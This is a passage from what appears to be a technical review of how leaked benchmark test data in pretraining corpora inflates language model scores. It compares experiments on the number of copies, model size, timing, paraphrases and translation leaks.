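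In Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question in the corpus raised accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on HellaSwag and PIQA. The 8-billion-parameter models also showed measurable memorization with fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter models. Wei and colleagues estimate that 500 billion tokens is roughly 3.7 times the compute-optimal amount for the 8-billion-parameter model, so 100 billion is about 0.74 times the compute-optimal amount. Bordt and colleagues found that contamination had large effects under similar conditions, so it's unsurprising that a single copy had a detectable effect.

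Putting so many kinds of material into one run could have distorted the results, so Wei and colleagues checked by training three smaller models, each with only one kind (test sets, private information or copyrighted text). Each model behaved like the combined one on the kind of material it was given.

### When the model has to write the answer

In a multiple-choice test, a faint memory can be enough to make the correct option slightly more probable than the others. A mathematics problem that requires a written solution demands more, because the model has to produce tens or hundreds of tokens without a serious mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues studied this case with MATH. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, using the architecture of the Qwen 3 models. Each model had its own number of copies, and a program checked whether its final answers were mathematically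 equivalent to the correct ones. (The widely used scoring software had a bug and marked only about 70% of the benchmark's own solutions as correct. Its developers fixed this after Schaeffer and colleagues reported it.)

With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as poorly as the clean ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. Because the corpora are so small, the number of copies is a poor measure for comparing this threshold with the seemingly much lower one in the multiple-choice experiments. The table gives the dose for each model size, based on 1.4 million tokens per copy of MATH and 20 training tokens per parameter.

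| Copies | 34M | 62M | 93M | 153M | 344M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 21% | 11% | 7.5% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| 316 | 65% | 36% | 24% | 14% | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | Does not fit | Does not fit | 75% | 46% | 20% |
| 3,162 | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | 64% |

Some combinations of model size and number of copies are impossible because Schaeffer and colleagues fixed the total number of training tokens for each model size. They inserted the copies of MATH first and filled the remaining budget with web text. At 3,162 copies, MATH takes up 4.4 billion tokens, which fits only within the largest model's budget of 6.88 billion. At 1,000 copies, it would exceed the budget of each of the two smallest models.

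The jump near 100 copies therefore happened when MATH made up between 2% and 21% of all training data. Ordinary leaks don't reach such levels, since even 2% would mean about 2,000 copies of the full test set for a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens. The largest doses are better understood as deliberate training on MATH with some web text mixed in. They show what nearly complete memorization looks like, but a developer can't use them to determine how many leaked copies are too many.

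Because the budget was fixed, the contaminated models were also trained on less ordinary text than their clean counterparts. The difference was negligible at one copy. At 3,162 copies, the largest model was trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, roughly a third as much as its clean counterpart.

#### Loss below the "irreducible error"

A model's score can stay near zero while its predictions improve, so Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss on the reference solutions. For each number of copies R, they fitted a curve that relates the loss L to the amount of computation C used in training:

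L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

The second term shrinks as computation grows, at a rate set by α. The first term, E, is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For clean models, the fit gave E = 3.594, or a typical probability of about 2.7% for the correct next token. With 316 copies, E fell to 0.0347, or a typical probability of about 97%.

With one copy of MATH in the corpus, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594. If the curve fitted to the clean models held indefinitely, no amount of computation would get a clean model's loss that low. In this sense, Schaeffer and colleagues write that one copy can be worth more than an "infinite" amount of computation.

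The claim extrapolates heavily from a fit to five small models, the largest of which used only about 100 times as much computation as the smallest. The floor of 3.594 applies to this series of models on this corpus, and a better corpus or architecture might have a much lower floor. A lower loss also does not mean a higher benchmark score, because models trained with one copy still solved almost none of the problems. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their finding may conflict with work that found little verbatim memorization after a single exposure, but they do not resolve the disagreement.

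#### Solution length and temperature

To recite a memorized solution, a model has to get every token right, so the probability of success is the product of the individual token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 99%, the model will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. In the experiment, scores fell as solutions became longer.

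The loss usually changes over the course of a solution, because each memorized token makes the next one easier to recognise. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at position t as:

L(t) ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

Here, E is the loss that remains late in a long solution, A sets the size of the part that fades, and α sets how fast it fades. The sum of the losses determines the probability of completing the solution. If E is clearly above zero, this probability falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero but α is at most 1, the probability falls towards zero more slowly. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the losses add up to a finite total, so the probability levels off above zero as solutions get longer. Schaeffer and colleagues call this last case "deterministic lock-in".

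The formula fits most of the models, but in the most contaminated large ones the loss rises again late in the text. Only 100 of the 5,000 solutions are longer than 800 tokens, and these seem harder to memorize than the rest.

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses the next token, also affects recitation. At a temperature of 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. Scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56. Between 0 and 1, they fell by a factor of about 2 for models with 10 copies or fewer and by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

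How much contamination inflates scores on a written test thus depends partly on how the evaluator samples the answers. A single wrong token can make a memorized solution go wrong, while a model that can do the mathematics may have several ways to reach the answer. The experiments couldn't test the second part of this explanation, because the models were too small to solve MATH problems they hadn't seen.

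### Longer training

The earlier experiments mostly used short training runs. Commercial models usually train for much longer relative to their size, which can greatly weaken the effect. Bordt and colleagues trained their 124-million-parameter model for different lengths, spreading 12 copies of each question evenly through each run. The copies added 14.7 points at the compute-optimal length and 18 points at twice that length. At 15 times the compute-optimal length, the difference from the holdout was too small to detect.

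In another experiment with the same model, they inserted all the copies in a short window, between one and two times the compute-optimal length, and then continued training on clean text. The gap in loss between contaminated and held-out questions peaked at the end of the window. After another 2.5 billion tokens (one compute-optimal length), the gap had shrunk considerably, but the model was still more accurate on contaminated questions than on held-out ones at every level of repetition. After five compute-optimal lengths of clean text, the difference in accuracy was gone, even for questions with 144 copies.

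Forgetting depended on new text. When Bordt and colleagues continued the run by repeating the same 100 million tokens, the gap in loss stopped shrinking before it reached zero. This could matter for developers who train on a limited corpus several times, and a leaked question in that corpus would also appear again in every pass.

The effect also depended on when the copies appeared in training. It was smallest for questions that appeared mainly early, as expected if the model forgets. It was largest for questions whose copies were spread evenly over the run, even compared with those concentrated at the end, so spaced repetition seems to help the model remember. Copies leaked through scattered web pages would probably also be spread out this way if the developer shuffles the corpus.

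Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar weakening in written mathematics. They trained models for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the compute-optimal length, always with fresh text. Longer training reduced the loss on MATH for models with few copies of the test set and increased it for models with many. The number of copies at which longer training began to increase the loss fell from 32 for the 34-million-parameter model to 1 for the 93-million-parameter model. In the larger model, forgetting even one copy raised the loss more than the extra text lowered it. A rising loss shows that the advantage of contamination is shrinking, but the model may still have a much lower loss than the same model trained without the test set.

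The Hubble models extend this result to 8 billion parameters. The same material was inserted into runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and memorization grew more slowly with the number of copies in the longer runs on nearly all the tests, including those on book passages and biographies. Wei and colleagues also found less memorization when they inserted the material only at the start of training, and Bordt and colleagues saw rapid forgetting in a 7-billion-parameter model that they contaminated partway through training.

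All three studies kept the number of copies fixed while adding clean text. A developer who enlarges a corpus by collecting more of the web may also collect more copies of popular benchmarks. The share of the corpus made up of test questions would then fall more slowly than the growth in training data suggests, or might not fall at all. The strongest result, no detectable effect from 12 copies, comes from a model with only 124 million parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Hubble model was trained for only roughly 3.7 times its compute-optimal length, so it doesn't show whether the effect would vanish at 15 times.

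### Effects on other questions

The near-duplicate questions that Bordt and colleagues found in their benchmarks could have contaminated the holdout. PiQA, for instance, has two items that ask how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door." If one went into the corpus 144 times and the other into the holdout, the holdout score would rise and the measured inflation would be too low.

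They therefore compared the texts of all the questions and removed one of each pair that differed by only a few characters relative to their length. To remove every duplicate from Social-I-QA, they had to discard 29,756 of its 33,410 questions, though many of the discarded questions were probably not duplicates. They removed 1,416 of 10,042 from HellaSwag. To test the deduplication, they trained a heavily contaminated model that scored above 97% on the questions it had seen. On 10,000 held-out questions, it scored 42.2% and a clean model scored 41.9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

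The filter makes the measurement valid, but it also excludes an effect that a real leak could have. If a benchmark contains many near-duplicates, leaking some of its questions could raise scores on others that never appeared in the corpus. This happened by accident in the Hubble experiments. ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words, contains groups of items that share the same opening sentence, and Wei and colleagues had inserted items from the same group different numbers of times. The standard models scored close to zero on ELLie, while the perturbed models scored above 50% even on items that were never inserted. Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to study dilution.

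On other benchmarks, training on some items did little to improve performance on the rest. Perturbed Hubble models did slightly better than the standard ones on unseen PopQA questions and in some versions of the HellaSwag test, but worse on unseen WinoGrande items.

The WinoGrande results show most clearly how narrow the memorized knowledge can be. The benchmark's items come in pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. In an invented example, "The lamp did not fit in the box because the ___ was too large" requires "lamp", but changing "large" to "small" makes the answer "box". Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence from each pair. The perturbed models then did worse on the other sentence than on unseen items, presumably because they had learned to associate the opening words with the answer to the inserted sentence.

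Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande items into the training corpus as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions with the answer. When they tested the multiple-choice items as sentences to complete, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. A leak in one format can therefore leave the score in another unchanged or even reduce it, so inflation depends on whether the evaluator uses the leaked format.

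Schaeffer and colleagues tested two altered versions of the MATH problems, one reworded with the same numbers and one with new numbers in the same wording. Models trained on up to 316 copies of the original test set solved at most 0.04% of the altered problems (2 out of 5,000). They had not learned a method they could transfer. But models trained without the test set also solved almost nothing, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal any transfer that depends on existing mathematical ability. A more capable model might connect a reworded problem with the solution it remembers.

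### Training on paraphrases

Wei and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the corpus contains reworded questions and the benchmark uses the originals. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and replaced the inserted MMLU questions with paraphrases written by another language model. A question that would have appeared 64 times appeared in 64 different wordings instead. Both models scored no better than chance on the original questions.

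Fine-tuning experiments have produced very different results. Bordt and colleagues recount that a Llama 2 model gained more than 20 points after Yang, Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned it on reworded test items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* also found that reworded duplicates in the fine-tuning data raised scores. These results do not necessarily mean that paraphrases matter only in fine-tuning.

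The difference between the models is a strong reason for caution. The standard 8-billion-parameter Hubble model scored 28.0% on MMLU after 100 billion tokens, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 53.9% after 500 billion. MMLU requires a model to give the letter of the correct option out of four, and a model that has hardly learned to do this may be unable to use what it knows about the question. A paraphrase run with 500 billion tokens would have been a better test, but Wei and colleagues stopped both runs at 100 billion.

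Their own results on biographies support this explanation. When they also replaced the invented biographies with paraphrases, the models evidently still learned the facts during pretraining. Given everything else in a person's biography, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the missing detail correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies in some tests.

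The amount and timing of exposure also differ. In Hubble, all inserted material together made up 0.08% of the tokens and was spread over the whole run. The Llama 2 model trained on rephrased questions after pretraining, with no further web text before the test. Separating these explanations would require training the same capable model on the same paraphrases in both ways, once spread through pretraining and once after it.

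## Inserting test questions partway through pretraining

Training a new model from scratch for every kind of leak takes too much compute as models grow. Researchers can instead resume a clean run from one of its checkpoints, which lets them add test questions at a chosen point in ordinary pretraining.

### Checkpoint branching

In a method called checkpoint branching, researchers load a saved state of the model, replace a small share of the upcoming training samples with test items, and finish the planned run with all other settings unchanged. The contaminated and clean models have the same history up to the branch and are trained on nearly the same data after it, so few other differences can affect the comparison.

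The saved state has to include more than the weights. Adam, a widely used optimisation algorithm, adjusts each weight using running averages of its recent gradients, which indicate how a small change to the weight would affect the loss. Without these averages, the first updates after the restart would differ from those in the original run. The researcher also needs the order of the remaining data and the model's position in the learning-rate schedule. A common choice is the cosine schedule:

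learning rate = minimum + ½ × (maximum − minimum) × (1 + cos(π × t))

Here, t is the fraction of the run completed, excluding a short warm-up at the start. The learning rate is 79% of the way from its minimum to its maximum at t = 0.3, 35% at t = 0.6, and 2% at t = 0.9. A test item that appears at 30% of the run can therefore change the weights much more than one that appears at 90%.

When continuing to train a finished model, an experimenter can leave the learning rate at its minimum, so that each test item changes the weights very little, or raise it again, which may disturb what the model has already learned. Neither option matches what happens when a model trains on a leaked web page in the middle of an ordinary run.

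In 2024, Palavalli and colleagues continued training a finished GPT-2 model on contaminated data. They could therefore compare types of contamination, but they could not determine how the same test items would have affected GPT-2 if they had appeared during its original pretraining.

Researchers cannot use branching to study a leak that happens before the first saved checkpoint. All the branches also inherit the same random starting weights and data order. This reduces chance differences between the clean and contaminated runs, but another starting point might give somewhat different results.

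### Leaked translations

Kocyigit and colleagues studied leaks in machine translation, using branching to cut the total computing they needed by more than half. They trained clean models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same 325 billion tokens, of which about 60% were English text, 35% were text in other languages, and 5% were sentences paired with their translations.

The leaked material came from the 2023 test sets of WMT, an annual machine translation conference. To clean these sets, the researchers searched the corpus for matching sequences of eight tokens. They dropped a test example if its longest match covered more than 70% of either the source sentence or the translation. This removed 681 examples and left 9,491.

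They then varied three things:

- **Content:** the source sentence alone, the translation alone, or both together in the format of the test.
- **Copies:** 1, 10 or 100.
- **Timing:** at 30%, 60% or 90% of the run, or spread randomly between 30% and 90%.

With further variants, this made 42 conditions for each model size. Test items replaced less than 5% of the samples in any batch. If a sentence and its translation together take up 100 tokens, 100 copies of the WMT examples come to about 95 million tokens, or 0.03% of the run.

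#### What BLEU measures

The main measure was BLEU, which compares the wording of a translation with that of a human reference:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here, p₁ is the share of single words in the model's translations that also occur in the references, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. BP penalizes translations shorter than the references. An exact copy of the references scores 100, while correct translations in different words can score much lower. A model that has memorized the reference wording can therefore gain many points even if its translations were already good, so a rise of 10 BLEU points is not comparable to a rise of 10 percentage points in accuracy.

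#### Size, copies and content

The table gives the average change in BLEU from test data leaked 90% of the way through pretraining, calculated from the scores Kocyigit and colleagues report for 13 translation directions. The clean models averaged 15.2 BLEU points at 1 billion parameters and 22.5 at 8 billion.

| Leaked text | Copies | Change at 1 billion parameters | Change at 8 billion parameters |
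|---|---|---|---|
| Source and translation | 1 | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| Source and translation | 10 | +3.4 | +8.0 |
| Source and translation | 100 | +5.2 | +14.6 |
| Source only | 100 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Translation only | 100 | +0.6 | +1.1 |

Across all conditions with full pairs, the largest gains were about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. On average, the effect was 2.5 times as great on the larger model. The average gain kept rising with the number of copies, although for some languages the gain shrank at high numbers.

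Both models trained on the same data, so the comparison isolates the effect of size. However, the smaller model therefore trained for about 16 times its compute-optimal length and the larger one for only about twice. If the training data had grown with the model, the difference might have been smaller, as it was in the multiple-choice experiments by Bordt and colleagues.

Leaking only the source or only the translation had little effect, presumably because neither links a sentence to its reference translation. Kocyigit and colleagues also inserted the source and the translation as separate, unlabelled samples, with one copy of each late in the run. This inflated scores more than inserting the translation alone, especially when both samples were in the same batch, but less than inserting a properly formatted pair. Such a leak is realistic because websites may store the two halves of a translation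 test set in separate files.

#### Better translation or memory

The scores on the unseen 2024 test sets indicate how much of the gain reflects better translation. The table gives the larger model's average gains after a late leak of full pairs, in the five translation directions that have scores for both years.

| Copies | Gain on the leaked 2023 tests | Gain on the unseen 2024 tests |
|---|---|---|
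| 1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 2.9 |

With a single copy, the model gained almost as much on the unseen tests as on the leaked ones, but with 100 copies, most of the gain was specific to the leaked sentences. These are averages, and the single-copy results varied widely between language pairs. From English to German, the model gained 3.4 BLEU points on the leaked test and 1.1 on the unseen one, while from English to Japanese it lost 0.2 on the leaked test and gained 2.3 on the unseen one. Kocyigit and colleagues also caution that BLEU changes on different test sets are not strictly comparable. Even so, comparing only with the clean model would overstate how much a single copy inflates scores, because it would count genuine improvement as contamination.

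#### Languages the model doesn't know

Leaks had hardly any effect on languages the model had not learned. The researchers also inserted test sentences in Wolof, Yoruba and Acehnese (written in Arabic script), three languages they had deliberately left out of the corpus. After 100 copies, the larger model still scored below 2 BLEU when translating each into English. Even immediately after the insertion, scores rose by only 1 to 3 points.

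Leaks raised scores more for translation out of English, even though the models were better at translating into English. A model apparently needs some knowledge of a language to benefit from leaked sentences, but it may have less to gain from them if its score without the leak is already high.

### How quickly the effect fades

Kocyigit and colleagues tracked the 8-billion-parameter model's German-to-English score through training. When they inserted 100 copies of the test data 30% of the way through the run, the score jumped to about 70 points. It then fell to about 40 over roughly 100,000 steps of clean training. These figures appear to be total scores rather than gains over the clean model, which finished at 33.6. If so, the early leak inflated the final score by only about 6 points.

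The same leak at 90% of the run caused a smaller jump, as expected given the lower learning rate, but the gain had much less time to fade. The model finished at 47.6 points, 14 above the clean model. Spreading the copies between 30% and 90% of the run produced no sharp peak but gave the highest final score. The other translation directions generally followed the same pattern.

Bordt and colleagues observed a similar decline with multiple-choice questions. They resumed training the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models from public checkpoints and inserted all of HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and PiQA four times. They used the original OLMo runs as the clean baseline.

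The leak immediately raised the larger model's accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. After another 25,000 steps, or 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that increase had disappeared. Accuracy no longer differed significantly from the clean model's on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy, but it was still about 2 points higher on HellaSwag and PiQA. The smaller model gained 15 points and had lost 96% of that increase after 1% of its remaining training.

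The larger model has 5.9 times as many parameters as the smaller one. When Bordt and colleagues stretched the smaller model's forgetting curve by that factor, it nearly matched the larger model's. This suggests that the amount of new text needed to forget leaked test questions grows in proportion to model size, although two models are too few to establish a general rule.

They did not continue either model to the end of its original run, so the final inflation is unknown. The trend suggests it would have been small. But the copies all appeared in one short stretch of training, unlike copies scattered across the web.

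### Early, late and evenly spread leaks

Kocyigit and colleagues argue that fine-tuning and extended pretraining may exaggerate the effect of real leaks, because both show the model test items at the end of training. Their results only partly support this. Inserting test items 90% of the way through the run inflated the final score more than inserting them at 30% or 60%, but spreading them evenly across the run inflated it even more. They consider the even spread more realistic because developers normally shuffle their data. An experiment that inserts all the copies late would therefore underestimate the effect of the more realistic leak.

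Fine-tuning experiments can still exaggerate the effect of contamination because they usually test the model before it has had time to forget. In the larger OLMo model, testing right after insertion would show scores inflated by an average of 17 points, but most of that inflation later disappeared. It's less clear how much an immediate test would exaggerate the effect of copies spread over the whole run, because some of those copies appear shortly before the end. Moving the insertion point within pretraining also doesn't test the effect of the much higher dose in fine-tuning.

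The Hubble models provide another test of timing, with different results. Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Four received all the inserted texts within a single quarter of the run, and two within a single half. They compared these with their main model of the same size, which received the insertions throughout the run.

The model that received the texts in the first quarter of training did not retain them. Checkpoints show that its memorization of Wikipedia passages and news sentences with 256 copies grew while the copies were appearing, peaked after the last copy, and then declined. The model that received the texts in the last quarter retained more than the model that received them evenly throughout training. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training.

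| Study | Timing compared | Clean training after the latest copies | Strongest final effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocyigit and colleagues, 1 and 8 billion parameters | 30%, 60% or 90% of the run, or spread between 30% and 90% | Up to the last 10% of the run | Even spread |
| Bordt and colleagues, models trained from scratch | Questions grouped by the average position of their randomly placed copies | Little or none | Even spread |
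| Wei and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | One quarter, one half or the whole run | None | Last quarter |

The studies agree that early leaks have the weakest final effect, but not on whether late or evenly spread leaks have the strongest. The following explanations are hypotheses, since no experiment has distinguished between them.

In the Hubble run, the last-quarter window continued to the final step, so no clean training followed in which the model could forget the latest copies. In Kocyigit's translation experiment, clean training followed the late leak. Had that leak continued to the end of training, it might have had a larger effect than the evenly spread copies there too.

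"Evenly spread" meant different things in the two experiments. In the Hubble run, some of the evenly spread copies fell in the first quarter, and the model had probably forgotten those by the end. The translation experiment put no copies in the first 30% of the run, so it avoided the period in which copies seem to matter least.

A quarter of the Hubble run lasted about 12,000 steps, so the repetitions could be spaced apart. The late translation leak was more concentrated, and a model may remember less from repetitions that are close together. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, may also have weakened the leak's effect. Kocyigit and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why evenly spread sentence pairs improved scores most on the unseen 2024 tests.

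Both studies lowered the learning rate on a cosine schedule. On such a schedule, the rate has completed about 85% of its fall by 75% of the run, when the last Hubble window opened, and about 98% by 90% of the run. The first copies in that window could therefore change the weights more than those in the late translation leak.

A model raises its BLEU score by writing the reference translation, which may require more complete memorization than many of the Hubble tests do. Some of those tests only measure how probable the model considers a passage or which of several answers it prefers. The Hubble timing runs also used only 1-billion-parameter models, so they do not show whether larger models respond to timing the same way.

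To separate these explanations, researchers could insert the same items in narrow and wide windows near the end of one run, with different amounts of clean training afterwards. The result would matter for real models because not all leaks are spread evenly through training. If test questions end up in the midtraining data, the model will see them late and have little time to forget them.

### Deliberate leakage in full-size models

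The developers of the Gaperon models deliberately inserted benchmark data late in training. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on 3, 4 and 2 trillion tokens respectively, far more than in the controlled experiments. *Gaperon* describes contaminated versions, called Garlic, at all three sizes. The inserted data came from a collection of more than 40 benchmarks that included both training and test sets. For some benchmarks, the developers shuffled the answer options to make memorization and detection harder.

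At 8 billion parameters, the comparison is close to branching two models from one checkpoint, because Garlic and its uncontaminated counterpart, Pepper, trained the same way until the last 100 billion tokens. Pepper then trained on a mixture with about 20% instruction-like data, while Garlic trained on a mixture that included the leaked benchmarks. Pepper had already trained on some of the benchmarks' official training sets, but not deliberately on their test sets. The difference between the two models also includes any effect of the other changes in the final mixture.

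The table gives accuracy in percent for Pepper and Garlic when the prompt includes five solved examples. The overall averages cover different benchmarks at each size.

| Parameters | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 38.8 → 39.1 | 51.8 → 53.5 | Not reported | 58.2 → 58.6 |
| 8 billion | 54.9 → 59.2 | 72.7 → 74.5 | 52.0 → 64.9 | 67.1 → 70.1 |
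| 24 billion | 55.9 → 70.9 | 75.6 → 88.3 | 52.2 → 79.8 | 65.9 → 81.1 |

The largest model gained far more than the others. Its size may explain this, but it was also the least overtrained. From smallest to largest, the three models trained for about 100, 25 and 4 times their compute-optimal lengths.

Not every score rose. On the French version of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 71.9% to 56.7%.

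#### How much leaked data it took

The developers also varied the share of benchmark data in the 8-billion-parameter model's final stage. They needed 16% to match the average score of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. Because the final stage was 100 billion tokens long, that meant 16 billion tokens of benchmark data. This was only 0.4% of the full run, but still a very large amount of exposure. At the highest shares, the model went through the benchmark collection several hundred times.

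Even so, the model did not reach perfect accuracy. This is surprising because 144 copies brought the much smaller models that Bordt and colleagues trained from scratch above 95%. *Gaperon* proposes that the other training data kept the model from fitting the benchmarks completely. Shuffling the answer options, which Bordt and colleagues did not do, may also have contributed, because a memorized answer letter is unreliable when the order changes.

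The Gaperon paper contrasts its result with early contamination, which it says seems to allow complete memorization, and cites the Hubble models as evidence. However, the Hubble runs that tested insertion timing suggest the opposite, and the strong memorization in the main Hubble models came from insertions spread over the whole run.

At shares above 75%, the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model appeared to memorize the benchmark text. Its scores then depended heavily on the exact wording of the prompt, and a slight change in format could make them collapse. The developers therefore limited their main comparison to shares up to 75%.

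#### Benchmarks that did not leak

The contaminated models also improved on some benchmarks that were not in the leaked collection. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Pepper | Garlic, 8% benchmark data | Garlic, 16% | Garlic, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CareQA (healthcare questions) | 39.4 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 54.8 |
| PROST (physical reasoning) | 32.8 | 33.1 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
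| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| ANLI, first round (logical relations between sentences) | 40.5 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 |

Only CareQA improved greatly. One possible reason is that the leaked data taught the model how to handle multiple-choice questions. Its MMLU scores fit this explanation. Garlic scored 18.8 points higher than Pepper without solved examples in the prompt (62.1% against 43.4%), but 12.8 points higher with five examples, which show the model what kind of answer to give. The leaked data may also have taught it some medical knowledge, which would help with MMLU's questions on medicine.

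Intensive leakage can also raise scores on a new benchmark, at least when its format or subject resembles the leaked material. This complicates a common check for contamination, in which an evaluator may suspect a leak if a model does well on an old benchmark and poorly on a new one. The rise on CareQA is therefore not proof that the model is uncontaminated.

#### The cost to general quality

To test whether the leaked benchmark data harmed the models' writing, the developers had them continue short children's stories. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded the continuations from 1 to 5. As the share of benchmark data rose from zero to 50%, grades for coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point, while grades for grammar hardly changed.

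In this comparison, the model with no benchmark test data was an earlier version called Young. The Garlic models had trained on a further 500 billion tokens, of which only the last 100 billion included the leaked collection. Some of the decline between Young and Garlic could come from the 400 billion tokens in between, which contained more instruction-like text and some benchmark training sets. The differences among the Garlic versions are better evidence of harm from the leaked data, because they differed mainly in how much of it they trained on.

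## Why the same test data has different effects in different designs

In Bordt and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 12 copies of each test question raised a small model's accuracy by 14.7 points in a run of compute-optimal length, but had no detectable effect in a run 15 times as long. Sun and colleagues raised one model's score by 83 points by fine-tuning it on three copies. Designs differ in the amount of test data, model size, learning rate, the spacing of the copies and the training that follows. Each of these differences can make a simulation overstate or understate the effect of a real leak.

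### Dose and incentive

*The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu et al., 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, proposes that how much a model memorizes a test set depends on its capacity and its incentive. Capacity is the number of parameters, and incentive is the relative reduction in training loss that memorizing the test data would bring. Training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the average loss, so common text influences them more than rare text. In this framework, test data is the dose, benchmark performance is the response, and model size affects how strong the response is.

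A simplified formula, which is not the paper's own scaling relationship, illustrates the incentive:

relative loss reduction = d × (loss on test tokens before memorizing − loss after) / average loss on all tokens

Here, d is the dose. Suppose the average loss is 3 on both the test tokens and all tokens, and memorizing brings the loss on the test tokens close to zero. Memorizing the test set then reduces the overall loss by a fraction equal to the dose. A model trained only on the test set can remove almost all its loss this way. With one copy of MATH among 15 trillion tokens, memorizing would remove about 0.000009% of the loss, and learning almost any pattern that recurs in web text would remove more.

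This account fits the two runs by Bordt and colleagues fairly well. Twelve copies in the longer run are the same dose as 0.8 copies in the compute-optimal run. Four copies added 5.9 points in the compute-optimal run, or about 1.5 per copy, so 0.8 copies should add little more than 1 point, too little for the experiment to detect reliably. But at twice the compute-optimal length, 12 copies added 18 points, although the dose was half that of 12 copies at the compute-optimal length. This may be chance, or a better-trained model may make more use of what it memorizes.

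Beyond some point, adding more copies of the test data can also lower scores. Jiang and colleagues found that their models did worse on some benchmarks beyond about 10 copies, and they suggest that the turning point depends on the size of the model and the corpus. Wei and colleagues cite experiments by Hernandez and colleagues (2022) in which general performance fell significantly when repeated text made up more than 3% of the corpus. Many fine-tuning recipes exceed that share, so an experiment with an extreme dose could damage the model and understate the effect of a moderate leak.

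*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) fits loss curves for MATH that each keep the number of copies fixed while computation grows, so they are not dose-response curves in this sense. The models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so a hundredfold increase in computation means ten times the parameters, ten times the tokens and a tenth of the dose. Capacity therefore rises as the dose falls along each curve, which makes it risky to extrapolate the curve to unlimited computation.

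### How far apart the doses are

The table compares doses across designs. Its last row uses the 1.4 million tokens of the MATH test set. For the two mixed fine-tuning recipes, the table gives the share of samples, which equals the share of tokens only if all samples are equally long.

| Setting | Copies of each item | Share of the training data | Relative to the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the test set alone | One per epoch, often 3 to 20 | 100% | 11 million times |
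| Mild recipe of Sun and colleagues, benchmark of 1,000 items | 3 | 13% | 1.4 million times |
| Mixing at 1 to 1,000, as for the TED adapters | Up to 20 | 0.1% | 11,000 times |
| All Hubble insertions, 100 billion tokens | 0 to 256 | 0.08% | 8,600 times |
| All Hubble insertions, 500 billion tokens | 0 to 256 | 0.016% | 1,700 times |
| Bordt and colleagues, 10,000 questions in the 774-million-parameter run | 1 | 0.003% | 350 times |
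| MATH in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens | 1 | 0.000009% | 1 |

The 20 epochs in the first row come from *BeyondBench* (2025), which describes fully fine-tuning five models with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 32. The training problems came from the benchmark's own generator but differed from the test problems.

Based on dose alone, fine-tuning on test data should greatly overstate the effect of a pretraining leak. Compute-optimal pretraining should also overstate it if the real model trained for much longer with the same number of copies in its corpus. Experiments understate the effect when the real corpus contains far more copies than the experimenter assumed. Timing also matters, because a single copy of MATH makes up 0.0014% of the tokens in a 100-billion-token midtraining stage, about 150 times its share of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

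A whole benchmark's share of the training data can be misleading when benchmarks differ in size. If two benchmarks with 1,000 and 10,000 equally long questions each leak once, the second one's share is ten times as large, but the model sees each question equally often. The Hubble figures also include inserted text other than test questions. A question's own frequency is probably more useful than the total share for predicting whether a model will remember it.

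### Model capacity

A larger model can store more, so it should gain more from the same amount of contamination. Experiments that keep the corpus fixed support this, including one on speech recognition systems, which use language models to choose between possible transcriptions. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) describes pretraining language models on corpora that contained the source books of the LibriSpeech test sentences. Perplexity on the leaked sentences improved most in the largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters. Contamination also lowered the probability of sentences that had not leaked, so comparing leaked and unleaked sentences would exaggerate the benefit to the leaked ones.

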